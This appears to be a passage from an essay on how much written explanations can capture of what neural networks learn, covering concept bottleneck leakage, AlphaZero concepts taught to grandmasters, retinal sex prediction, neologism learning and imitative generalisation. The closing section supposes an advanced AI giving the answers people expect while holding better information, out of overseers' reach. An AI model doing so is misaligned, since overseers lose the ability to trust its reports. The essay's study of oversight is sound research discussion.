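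The reader in this definition is a small network with 500 hidden units, which Yeh and colleagues train to turn the concept scores back into an activation that the rest of the original network then processes. This reader learns from many labelled examples, receives exact scores and can use any combination of them. A person would have only the names and a rough idea of how strongly each applies. The completeness score is therefore an upper limit on what a person could do with the words, and it would be the same if the concepts had no names.

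In their test on film reviews, a classifier with 90% accuracy sorted reviews into positive and negative, and four directions reached a completeness of 0.97. The researchers interpreted each direction from the ten-word passages closest to it. One set was full of words like "worst" and "awful", and another of words like "excellent" and "perfect". A third set seemed to discuss the plot without praising or criticising the film. Yet adding passages from that set to reviews raised the classifier's average score from 0.516 to 0.594, so they count as mildly positive. A reader who knew the direction only as "discusses the plot" would not expect this.

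Completeness also does not grow steadily as a list of concepts gets longer. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that answers yes when an odd number of concepts are present, with each concept independently present half the time. The full list has a completeness of 1, but leaving out any one concept lowers it to 0, because the missing concept reverses the answer half the time.

### How a score can carry more than its name

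A concept score is usually a probability rather than a yes or no, and it can convey information unrelated to the concept's name. Researchers call this leakage.

1. A network learns from yes-or-no labels to score how likely a picture is to show a 4.
2. Its score depends on how far the picture lies from the boundary the network has drawn between 4s and everything else. A 9 looks something like a 4 and gets 0.2, while a 0 gets 0.001.
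3. Both scores mean "probably not a 4", so someone who goes by the name learns the same thing about both pictures.
4. Another network, which has to tell odd digits from even ones, learns that pictures scoring about 0.2 are often odd.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) ran an extreme version of this test. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of digits and used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the only concepts. Both were false for every remaining picture, so their true values could not help tell odd from even. A network that received the graded scores was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had trained the concept scores before introducing the odd-or-even task, so they had not trained the scores to carry the answer.

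A classifier can be accurate even when its concepts mean nothing. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of possible images with random planes and treated the side of each plane an image fell on as a concept. With 100 of these concepts, graded scores gave 92.4% accuracy on the odd-or-even task, close to the 99% that a network reached from the pixels. Yes-or-no values gave 78.3%, so even yes-or-no values carry a good deal of unnamed information when there are enough of them.

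Leakage can also hide the absence of a concept that matters. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers for each case and trained models to predict whether at least two were positive. The bottleneck included concepts for only two of the three. Knowing just the signs of those two numbers gives 75% accuracy, because the answer is certain when the signs match and a guess when they differ. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%, unless training put a lot of weight on predicting the concepts correctly. Its scores for the two included concepts also carried information about the third.

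*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect a model's performance. The paper measures leakage by comparing two simple classifiers, one that predicts the answer from the true concept labels and one that predicts it from the model's scores. If the second classifier predicts better, the difference counts as leakage.

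One remedy is to round every score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data in which the concepts were uninformative by design. Graded scores still gave high accuracy, but rounding them lowered it to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts. Rounding is much less effective on the bird data.

### What the bird attributes convey on their own

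In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues gave classifiers only the attributes that a human annotator had recorded for each photograph, and no images. The best classifier identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time. Relative to the standard network of Koh and colleagues, this is a completeness of about 0.45, compared with 0.97 for the joint bottleneck.

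The figure is approximate, because only one person annotated each photograph and annotators sometimes recorded attributes of parts that were out of sight. Yes-or-no labels also discard differences of degree that an image network could legitimately use. But a large gap remains after allowing for these problems, and much of it comes from how researchers prepare the labels.

Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to smooth out the annotators' mistakes. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow received the label "black wings". All photographs of a species therefore share the same 112 answers, even when the wing is hidden. A network can recognise a crow from anything in the picture and then fill in the crow's answers. The species-level labels match the annotators' individual records for only about 82% of attributes, so a network that scored only what was visible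 would match those labels about 82% of the time. But the bottleneck models that Saralajew and colleagues trained reached about 95%.

They then trained simple classifiers on the models' concept scores, before and after rounding. The table includes a concept embedding model, which stores a list of numbers for each concept alongside its score and bases its decision on those lists.

| Model | Labels used in training | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from graded scores | Accuracy from yes-or-no scores |
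|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Joint bottleneck | Species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | Individual | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding | Species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept embedding | Individual | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With species-level labels, rounding lowers accuracy by less than a point, because the 112 yes-or-no answers still work as a code for the species. With individual labels, it lowers accuracy by 5 points for the joint bottleneck and 13 for the concept embedding model. Using only the embedding model's yes-or-no scores then gives 38.8% accuracy, about the same as using the annotators' own labels, but the full model is 67.5% accurate. Nearly 29 points of its accuracy depend on something other than whether each named attribute is present.

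Saralajew and colleagues also tried to keep species information out of the scores. They trained a network on the attributes alone and let each score depend only on a small patch of the image. Scores from a network given the whole bird predicted species with 72% accuracy. With patches 33 pixels wide, species accuracy fell to 43%, while the attribute scores remained fairly accurate (90%, down from 96%). Even smaller patches lowered species accuracy to 32% and then 16%, but they were often too small to show a shape or pattern, so the network was also failing to recognise the attributes. The researchers caution that switching to a patch-based network may change more than how much of the image each score can use.

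Training the patch-based network on species as well as attributes raised its accuracy at identifying species from 43% to 55%, but lowered the accuracy of its attribute scores from 90% to 71%. The attribute names therefore described what the scores measured less accurately than before.

Even the patch-based scores did not always describe the part of the bird they were named after. With species-level labels, scores for the body, wing and tail often depended on the head, presumably because it was a better clue to the species. Someone who corrected a wing score after looking at the wing would then change what the model uses as evidence about the head.

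### Adding a channel without names

A list of concepts rarely covers everything a task needs. Some researchers therefore let the classifier use extra numbers, z, computed from the image and given no names:

prediction = f(concept scores, z)

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) tested this on the birds using only 22 attributes. A bottleneck trained to avoid leakage identified 47.6% of the species, and a model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3%. The two models scored the 22 attributes about equally well.

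He argues that such leakage can be benign if the unnamed part supplies information the concepts lack and the information about each named concept stays in one place, where a person can correct it. To encourage both, he trained the model to identify the species accurately even after someone replaced its concept scores with the correct values.

He then compared the five most heavily weighted units for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, nearly as many as for two leak-free models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the special training, only 2.0 matched. The model with the unnamed channel therefore seems to use the named concepts in much the same way as a model that has only those concepts.

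This is a good argument for the design, since the leak-free model gives the same partial explanation and makes more mistakes. But the explanation is still incomplete, because about 26 points of accuracy come from units that no word describes. A reader who looks at only the five heaviest weights could also miss the combined effect of 500 lighter ones.

In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure how much a model depends on its unnamed channel. They replace the channel's content with a value that does not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data, so that only the concepts can affect the decision. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the proportion of inputs for which the prediction stays the same. A score of 1 means the concepts alone would have led to the same decision on every input.

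Several existing designs scored low when Debot and Marra trained them only for accuracy, even on adding the digits in two pictures, a task for which the concepts were sufficient. A model that uses an unnamed channel therefore doesn't necessarily hold knowledge that the words could not express, because its training may not have favored using the words.

The researchers then penalised models whose predictions changed when the channel was switched off. Accuracy fell from 84.94% to 84.75% for a model with a single layer of decision weights that judged whether a face was young. Its largest weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. The list of concepts could therefore supply almost all the information the model had been getting from the channel.

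The digit task was harder for these simple models, which could be accurate or independent of the channel, but not both. Debot and Marra explain why with the rule "exactly one of the two concepts is present". No weighted sum of the two concepts can express this rule, so the model uses the channel to hold combinations such as "the first but not the second". The tradeoff arises because the layer of weights cannot combine the named concepts, even though every part of the rule has a name.

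A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the answer than the true concepts do. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.0523, and another design scored 0.0017. But the second design predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores do not have to carry extra information, and they do not explain the decision.

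### From lists to free text

A bottleneck can also consist of sentences. Jacob Andreas, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine proposed an early version in *Learning with Latent Language* (2017). Their model first learns to carry out tasks from written descriptions. Given a few examples of a new task, it generates candidate descriptions and keeps the one that best fits the examples. It then applies only that description to new cases, so whatever it has learned from the examples has to fit into the description.

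A description of a whole task is the same for every case, so it cannot reveal the answer to any particular one, unlike the bird attributes, which describe each photograph and can leak its species. The difficulty is that readers may fill gaps in the description with their own knowledge.

The criteria for Reddit stories combine the two designs, since each is a general statement that also produces a score for every story. Like the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, their recovered share of about 0.57 overstates how much the words alone explain, because a trained model chose the weights for all 144 criteria. Leakage may also have raised the share. A language model that scores a story on whether its "micro-tension keeps pages turning" could be influenced by the story's general quality, and the score would then reflect more than that criterion.

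*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) applies the idea to the data that developers use to teach language models what people prefer. Each item consists of two responses and a record of which one someone chose. The task is to find a short list of written principles, called a constitution, from which a language model can reconstruct the choices:

best constitution = the c with at most n principles that maximises agreement(p_M(c), p_o)

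Here p_o is the original choices, and p_M(c) is the choices the language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of choices that are the same in both. A language model proposes principles that might explain the original choices. The algorithm then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests how well each accounts for the data, and discards those that do poorly.

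A language model can guess many of people's choices without being given any principles, so its rate of agreement with those choices is not the share that the principles recover. Suppose it agrees with 65% of the choices without the principles and 74% with them. The principles have then recovered 9 of a possible 35 points, a share of about 0.26. The share would be somewhat higher if people's inconsistency made perfect agreement impossible. The most informative data would come from people whose tastes differ from the model's, since its own judgement would then be of little help.

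Setting the limit n also means choosing explicitly how long the explanation can be. If other preferences are like those for the Reddit stories, where adding criteria seemed likely to bring almost no gain, lengthening the constitution would soon stop helping.

### Tasks that people have already defined in words

In a second task from Koh and colleagues, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The task uses 36,369 knee x-rays, and the model grades the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale. The ten concepts are signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The standard network's typical error was 0.441 of a grade, compared with 0.418 for the joint and sequential bottlenecks and 0.435 for the independent one.

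The independent bottleneck is the best evidence that the words themselves are sufficient. Its grading part learned from the radiologists' own assessments of the ten signs, so it could not learn to use extra information in the model's scores.

Corrections to the concept scores support the same conclusion. Replacing the model's scores for two of the signs with the radiologists' values reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But the same correction slightly increased the error of a joint model that the researchers had trained mainly to predict the grade accurately. This suggests that the joint model's scores no longer measured the signs they were named after.

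Words work well for the knees because radiologists use these same signs to assign the grade. The table sets this task beside the others.

| Task | Words | Recovered share | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Grading arthritis in knees | 10 signs | About 1 | The signs help define the grade |
| Sorting film reviews | 4 directions | 0.97 | The descriptions of the directions are loose |
| Ranking stories | 144 criteria | 0.57 | The scores may leak |
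| Identifying birds | 112 attributes | 0.45 | The labels are noisy |

A longer list of attributes might recover much of the loss on birds, so the low figure does not mean that birds are harder to describe than stories. Annotators recorded 312 attributes, but Koh and colleagues dropped those present in too few species after the majority vote. A birdwatcher would use a mark that only two or three species share to distinguish them from other birds.

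## Chess positions and retinal images: knowledge that has no words yet

A list of named signs works for arthritic knees because radiologists had already agreed on the signs. Nobody can draw up such a list for something experts haven't noticed. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that plays better than any person, seems to have learned some ideas that experts hadn't noticed. Networks that identify a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye seem to have done the same. In both cases, researchers tried to teach experts what the network had learned.

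### Looking for ideas that human games lack

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores how the game might continue. People already have names for much of what it learned. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from the network's activations.

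Other knowledge may be harder to match to human terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy from its deeper layers. The deeper layers may use other concepts, or they may hold the familiar ones in a form that their method can't read.

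In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used a three-step search to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They treated a concept as a direction in activation space that leads to a plan, meaning a sequence of moves.

1. The researchers take a position and record the line of play that AlphaZero prefers, along with worse lines that its search considered.
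2. They look for a direction v along which the activations are larger throughout the preferred line (z⁺) than throughout a worse one (z⁻):

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

3. They look for other positions in which the same direction separates the preferred line from a worse one. These positions, called prototypes, serve as examples of the concept.

Many directions can satisfy the inequality, so the researchers chose one with a small sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most of its entries at zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They also used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

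Schut and colleagues tested whether they could teach each candidate concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They required a student that initially agreed with the final version's moves in the prototype positions less than 20% of the time, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it did as well on the concept as a version of AlphaZero that had gone through between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

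A second filter was meant to remove ideas that people already have. The researchers fed both grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main directions in each set of activations. They then measured how well each set could reconstruct a concept's direction v:

novelty = ‖v − v_human‖² − ‖v − v_AlphaZero‖²

Here v_human and v_AlphaZero are the best approximations to v using the same number of directions from the human games and AlphaZero's games, respectively. A concept passed only if its novelty score was positive for every number of directions tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both filters. A positive score is indirect evidence of novelty, because it shows that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but some player may still have had the idea.

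### Teaching the grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then worked with four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles. Each received three or four concepts that the others did not see. First, the grandmasters looked for the best move in four positions per concept. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they tried to solve new positions for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

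The researchers never showed them a name or a description of a concept. They chose to teach by example partly because a generated explanation can go wrong. The method does not produce a written description anyway.

The table gives the grandmasters' scores before and after the study phase, which was not scored because they could see the answers. The maximum score used to calculate the recovered shares is full agreement with AlphaZero.

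| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Recovered share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 0.15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 0.29 |

All four players improved, and a combined share of 0.29 from four examples per concept is impressive for players who already knew nearly everything that people know about chess. But the numbers are small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because these changes imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts once. The gain would then be less than three standard errors from zero, which is still some evidence of learning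 but much weaker than the published figure suggests.

The study also had no control group of grandmasters. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance, as four positions are too few to even out differences in difficulty. Or the grandmasters may have learned only that the answers tended to be surprising, and looked harder for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players at this level search for such moves anyway. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have tested this explanation. The researchers made this comparison for the student network, and the prototypes did better, but that result can't be applied to people.

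### Describing a plan and describing a concept

The grandmasters wrote down their thoughts in each phase, so we can see how much they could put into words. One of them solved none of the four positions for one concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, where it provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead, and White would have been lost without that weakness.

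In another position for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster explained clearly that the move stopped a black knight from advancing, protected a pawn and put the queen on a better square for the sacrifice, an idea the grandmaster called "not natural".

Both plans can therefore be put into ordinary chess language, but it is much harder to say what they have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses tactical themes to exploit the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, and often involves improving the placement of pieces. That description would fit a lot of good chess, and a player who had read only that would hardly know when to provoke a pawn or move a queen. The researchers say that their explanations may not capture the concept's depth, and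 that the exact link between the two positions is not immediately clear.

The concept may be a single idea that chess has no word for, or the direction may pick out several loosely related ideas that no single word would fit. Practice on some of the prototypes helped the student network with the others, which shows that they share something useful but not that they share a single idea. No one gave the written description to a grandmaster who hadn't seen the examples, so the recovered share of the words alone is unknown.

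Schut and colleagues also tried to place the concept among familiar ones by graphing its relationships to directions for named concepts. They found that it was positively linked to White's control of space. This is a helpful hint, but it leaves out most of what a player would need.

### A person's sex in a photograph of the eye

Eye specialists routinely examine fundus photographs, which show the retina and its blood vessels. They did not know that these photographs reveal a person's sex until Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained a network that could predict it. *Learning from small data* reports the network's AUC as 0.97, which means that, given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network scores the man's higher for "male" 97% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.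 The network was trained on about 1.78 million images, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*.

The result surprised some researchers enough that they wanted it confirmed. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted that nobody had yet replicated it. They were responding to a paper by Yamashita and colleagues, who had looked for differences that people could use.

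*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* later described a network that clinicians had built without writing any code. Trained on 84,743 photographs, it identified sex correctly in 86.5% of other photographs from the same collection and in 78.6% of 252 photographs from a different clinic. At that clinic, it was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but 69.4% of eyes with disease of the fovea, the small central area responsible for sharp vision. This suggests that the network relies partly on the fovea.

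What the networks use is a separate question. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used existing explanation tools on a trained network as a source of hypotheses, then tested the hypotheses on photographs. The related abstract *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries* lists the five, out of nine, that held up on a new set of images. In male eyes:

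- the blood vessels are longer in total
- they have more branches
- they have more nodes
- they cover a larger area in the upper quadrant on the side of the temple
- the region around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, is darker.

Ophthalmologists already know the words for every item on this list, so they could have described the differences before the study if they had noticed them, much as chick sexers could have described the bead. But these descriptions are harder to apply than the rule about the bead because they are all matters of degree. "Longer vessels" doesn't specify how long the vessels must be, and men's and women's eyes may overlap considerably on each measure.

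Delavari and colleagues then trained 26 ophthalmologists to recognise the features. Beforehand, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance, or than 31 people without their expertise. Afterwards, they did much better, with an effect size of 2.63. An effect size divides the gain by the typical spread of individual scores, so it can't be turned into a recovered share without knowing that spread. If s is the spread and A is the network's accuracy, then

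recovered share = 2.63s / (A − 0.5)

If A is 86.5%, the figure for the clinicians' network, a spread of 5 percentage points would mean a gain of 13 points and a share of 0.36, and a spread of 8 points would mean a gain of 21 points and a share of 0.58. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and they compare the ophthalmologists with a different network from the one that the hypotheses came from. But they show that even when the effect size is very large, people may have learned only part of what a network has learned.

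The share would also reflect the training as a whole, not the five descriptions alone, because learning to recognise a feature takes more than reading its name. The list may be incomplete, so a reader who applied all five features perfectly could still miss something that some of these networks use. None of the five concerns the fovea specifically, although foveal disease seemed to matter to the clinicians' network.

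### The argument for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will have to invent new words for what networks learn, because existing words don't fit. Their premise is that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, even where the concepts look alike. In 2017, for example, OpenAI reported a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Because the name is familiar, people may assume that the model has the same idea of sentiment as they do. A new word would remind them that the model's concept probably differs from theirs in ways nobody has worked out yet.

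They also think that words settle at a useful level of detail. A term for one exact arrangement of chairs around one table would almost never be useful, while "thing" is so general that it conveys very little. Printing a network's weights is similarly too specific, and describing only its outputs is close to being too general. A good new word would fall between these extremes, and people could combine it with the words they already have.

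Hewitt and colleagues largely accept the objection that ordinary language can already describe anything, if necessary at length. But they argue that long descriptions are cumbersome, and compare using them to having to describe a house every time you mention one. Without the word "house", nobody could form "courthouse" or "houseboat" either. This is a good argument for new words, but it supports a weaker claim than the title of their paper. If the problem is only length and convenience, someone with enough patience might still be able to understand a model through existing vocabulary.

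Others expect the problem to disappear as models improve and their concepts converge on ours. Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap should widen, because a superhuman system can by definition do things that people don't know how to do. AlphaZero provides some evidence for both views, since it learned many human concepts by itself and apparently others that strong players had missed.

### Training a token to carry a meaning

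In their proposed method, neologism learning, researchers add a new token to a language model's vocabulary and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Training adjusts only the new token's embedding, e, which is the list of numbers that stands for the token inside the model:

best e = the e that minimises the average of loss(x, y⁺, y⁻)

Here x is a prompt that contains the token, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new token. y⁺ is a response that shows the behaviour the token should stand for, and y⁻ is one that doesn't. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to produce y⁺ and less likely to produce y⁻. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before when the token is absent.

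Early experiments used Google's Gemma. When repeatedly asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always answered 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. A token trained to mean "different from the last answer" made the guesses far more varied. To teach people something about Gemma, the researchers trained another token on the responses that Gemma itself rated highest, then asked for answers that were "extremely" or "extremely not" good in this new sense. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused, and refusals were often among its lowest-rated responses. The average ratings of the two kinds of answers differed modestly, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

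The token did not explain Gemma's standards in this experiment. People learned something about them by using the token and reading what came out.

### Asking the model for a definition

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went further and asked the model what its new words meant. They trained tokens for seven behaviours in a small version of Gemma 3, using 2,100 examples for each. They then asked the model twelve questions about each token, such as what kind of responses the word describes. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into one written instruction, which the researchers tested in place of the token. They measured how far the token and the instruction each moved Gemma from its normal score towards the score of the training responses, as a share of the gap between the two scores. This is a recovered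 share with Gemma itself as the reader. The table gives both shares, and the share for the best single-word synonym that Gemma offered.

| Behaviour | New token | Written definition | Best synonym |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
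| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average the definitions worked nearly as well as the tokens, even though Gemma had never seen a description of any of them. But a definition can produce the right behaviour without describing it correctly. The definition for wrong answers was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful and perhaps reply with one random word or a string of characters. The training responses came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers, which need not look like that. The definition still scored 127%, because a string of random characters is also a wrong answer.

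The definition for "like" closed only 32% of the gap. Neither vocabulary nor length can explain this failure, because a single sentence asking the model to use the word often was enough to produce the training responses. The definition described a solitary, awkward tone and mentioned "like" as one of several fillers. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini got even this from how often Gemma used the word in its answers, rather than from anything Gemma said about it.

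Some of the synonyms worked for models but would mislead a person. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a token trained on single-sentence answers, its output defined the token as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" among the synonyms. Asking for "a lack answer" then cut Gemma's responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65% of the gap to the training examples. It also cut the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. For long answers, "lengthy" is the word a person would use, but it closed only 13% of the gap.

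Other odd synonyms may have a simpler origin. Each embedding started as a copy of the embedding for an unrelated word, either "accurate" or "single". Gemma's synonyms for the short-answer token included "exact" and "precise", and its synonyms for the token for frequent use of "like" included "solitary" and "lone". These look like synonyms of the starting words, so the embeddings may have kept some of their original meaning through training.

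The larger limitation is that all seven behaviours had a verbal description from the start, because a strong language model had produced the training responses by following instructions such as "Be as concise as possible." The same is true of five more complex concepts the researchers tried, such as references to islands. The experiments therefore show that a model can often recover an existing description, but they can't show that it could define something nobody has yet described.

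The closest they came was a token for responses to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. People can state this criterion but can't easily describe the responses that meet it. Gemma met the criterion 67% of the time with the token, and 28% when given five examples in the prompt instead. So a token can convey a property that is hard to describe. The experiment tested the token's effect, not whether Gemma could explain it.

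### What a name can add

A new word shortens an explanation. If a pattern takes 300 words to describe and an author mentions it 50 times, naming it replaces 15,000 words with about 350. But the reader still needs the 300-word description, or some other way to learn the pattern. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept does not mean understanding it. They add that a new word can succeed only if the learner is able to grasp the concept, which is why they think world-class players were well suited to learning from AlphaZero.

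Researchers can teach a model a new word by setting the word's embedding directly, using thousands of examples and a program that measures every error, but they can't do this with a person. If the grandmasters had received only a name for each concept, such as "the zorn", they would have solved no more puzzles than before. The name would have become useful only after they had studied the positions, when it would have let them discuss the idea, ask whether a new position was an example of it and correct one another's use of the name.

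Those benefits are real, and over time they might even lead to a better description, as players compared cases and worked out what belonged under the name. But a name cannot replace the examples. The ophthalmologists had all the names they needed for the retinal features and still had to be trained to see the differences.

The number of examples needed to teach a new word depends on the learner. Hewitt and colleagues gave three models ten examples of a new word in the prompt, without training an embedding. Across five behaviours, the examples closed 46% of the gap for the small Gemma model, 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 86% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models received the same kind of prompt, so most of the difference must come from what they could infer from it.

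### Whether examples count as a verbal explanation

There is a reasonable case that examples count as an explanation in words. People learn many ordinary words from instances, and a dictionary that defined "red" without mentioning anything red would not be much help. The linguist J. R. Firth, on whose work neologism learning draws, held that a word gets its meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. Chess examples are also text. The bishop manoeuvre begins "9.Bg5 h6 10.Be3", and the whole lesson can be written down. On this view, the grandmasters received a written explanation that contained no general statements.

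The opposing case is that an explanation should state what the examples have in common, and a set of examples leaves the reader to work that out. Two readers can draw different rules from the same ten cases, as the Gemma and Gemini results suggest. An example also contains no claim about how the system works, so it can't be unfaithful in the way a statement can, and there is no claim to check. If examples were enough, text training data would count as a verbal explanation of the model trained on it, and every language model would already have a complete explanation that nobody could read.

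The second view is more useful for judging how much words can convey, although it shouldn't be applied too strictly. A normal explanation can include a few well-chosen examples beside a general statement. But when the statement is missing or nearly empty, as it is for AlphaZero's concept, the reader is learning from data. Photographs of retinas are an even clearer case, since a letter could convey them only as a list of pixel values.

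An experiment could measure separately how much the written description of a concept and the example positions help players. One group would receive only the description, another only the positions, and a third both, while a control group studied unrelated positions. The simulated sugar factory study came close to such a test, and twelve examples helped slightly more than an exactly correct rule. For AlphaZero's concepts, the group with only the description would probably gain very little, but nobody has run the experiment.

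## Supervising a model through a text that holds what it learned

The grandmasters could test AlphaZero's ideas by playing them out, but people who supervise an advanced AI system may have no such test. If the system proposes a plan whose effects will take years to appear, overseers who know less than it does may be unable to tell whether the plan is good or only looks good. Asking the system doesn't solve this, because developers can train it to answer truthfully only where people can recognise a good answer. On other questions, it may have learned to give the answer a person would give, even when it has better information.

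In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) proposed that developers search for a text that lets people make predictions as good as a trained network's, instead of training a network and then trying to find out what it has learned. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Beth Barnes (2021) explained a simplified version and called it a research proposal rather than an algorithm, because so many questions about it were open. The main one is whether a text can hold everything a network would have learned.

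### Huskies on snow

In Barnes's example, the people labelling photographs know dogs in general but not the breeds. They have one collection of labelled photographs and must label another. Every husky in the first collection stands on snow, but some in the second stand on grass. A network trained on the first collection may learn to label any picture with many white pixels in its lower half as a husky. This rule fits the first collection as well as a description of the dog would, but it fails for the huskies on grass.

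A prior is an expectation held before seeing the data. For example, most people would find it implausible that the name of a breed refers to snow. A network has something similar, because its design and training make it more likely to learn some rules than others, but Christiano argues that these tendencies are nowhere near a thoughtful person's prior. Imitative generalisation uses people's judgement in place of the network's tendencies.

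1. A search proposes written instructions, z, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf".
2. People judge how plausible the instructions are in themselves, and how likely each photograph's label is if the instructions are true.
3. The search looks for the instructions with the highest total score:

score(z) = log prior(z) + sum of log P(y | x, z)

4. People use the winning instructions to label a random sample of the new photographs. A network learns to imitate their labels and labels the rest.

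Here prior(z) is the probability that people assign to the instructions z, and P(y | x, z) is the probability they assign to label y for photograph x when they assume the instructions are true. The sum covers all the labelled photographs, but nobody has to consider more than one at a time. Since people can't judge every text the search tries, developers train two models to imitate their judgements and retrain them as the search reaches new kinds of text.

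The table gives the scores of two instructions, calculated with natural logarithms from invented probabilities. People give the description of the dog a prior probability of one in a thousand and the snow rule one in a million. But white ground is easier to recognise than a wolf-like face, so readers give the correct label a probability of 0.90 with the dog description and 0.99 with the snow rule.

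| Instructions | Log prior | Score with 50 photographs | Score with 100 photographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The dog's appearance | −6.9 | −12.2 | −17.4 |
| White ground | −13.8 | −14.3 | −14.8 |

The scheme selects the dog description with 50 photographs but the snow rule with 100, because the prior counts only once while every photograph adds to the snow rule's advantage in fit. That advantage outweighs the prior after about 73 photographs. If a better description of the dog raised its probability from 0.90 to 0.98, the snow rule would need about 680 photographs to overtake it. So if people can't describe a husky precisely enough, the system can become less safe as well as less accurate, because the scheme may select the rule it was meant to avoid.

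### What the scheme protects against

People judge what a husky on grass is, and the network in the last step only has to imitate their judgements on photographs drawn at random from the collection it will label. Christiano considers neural networks reliable under these conditions, at least on average.

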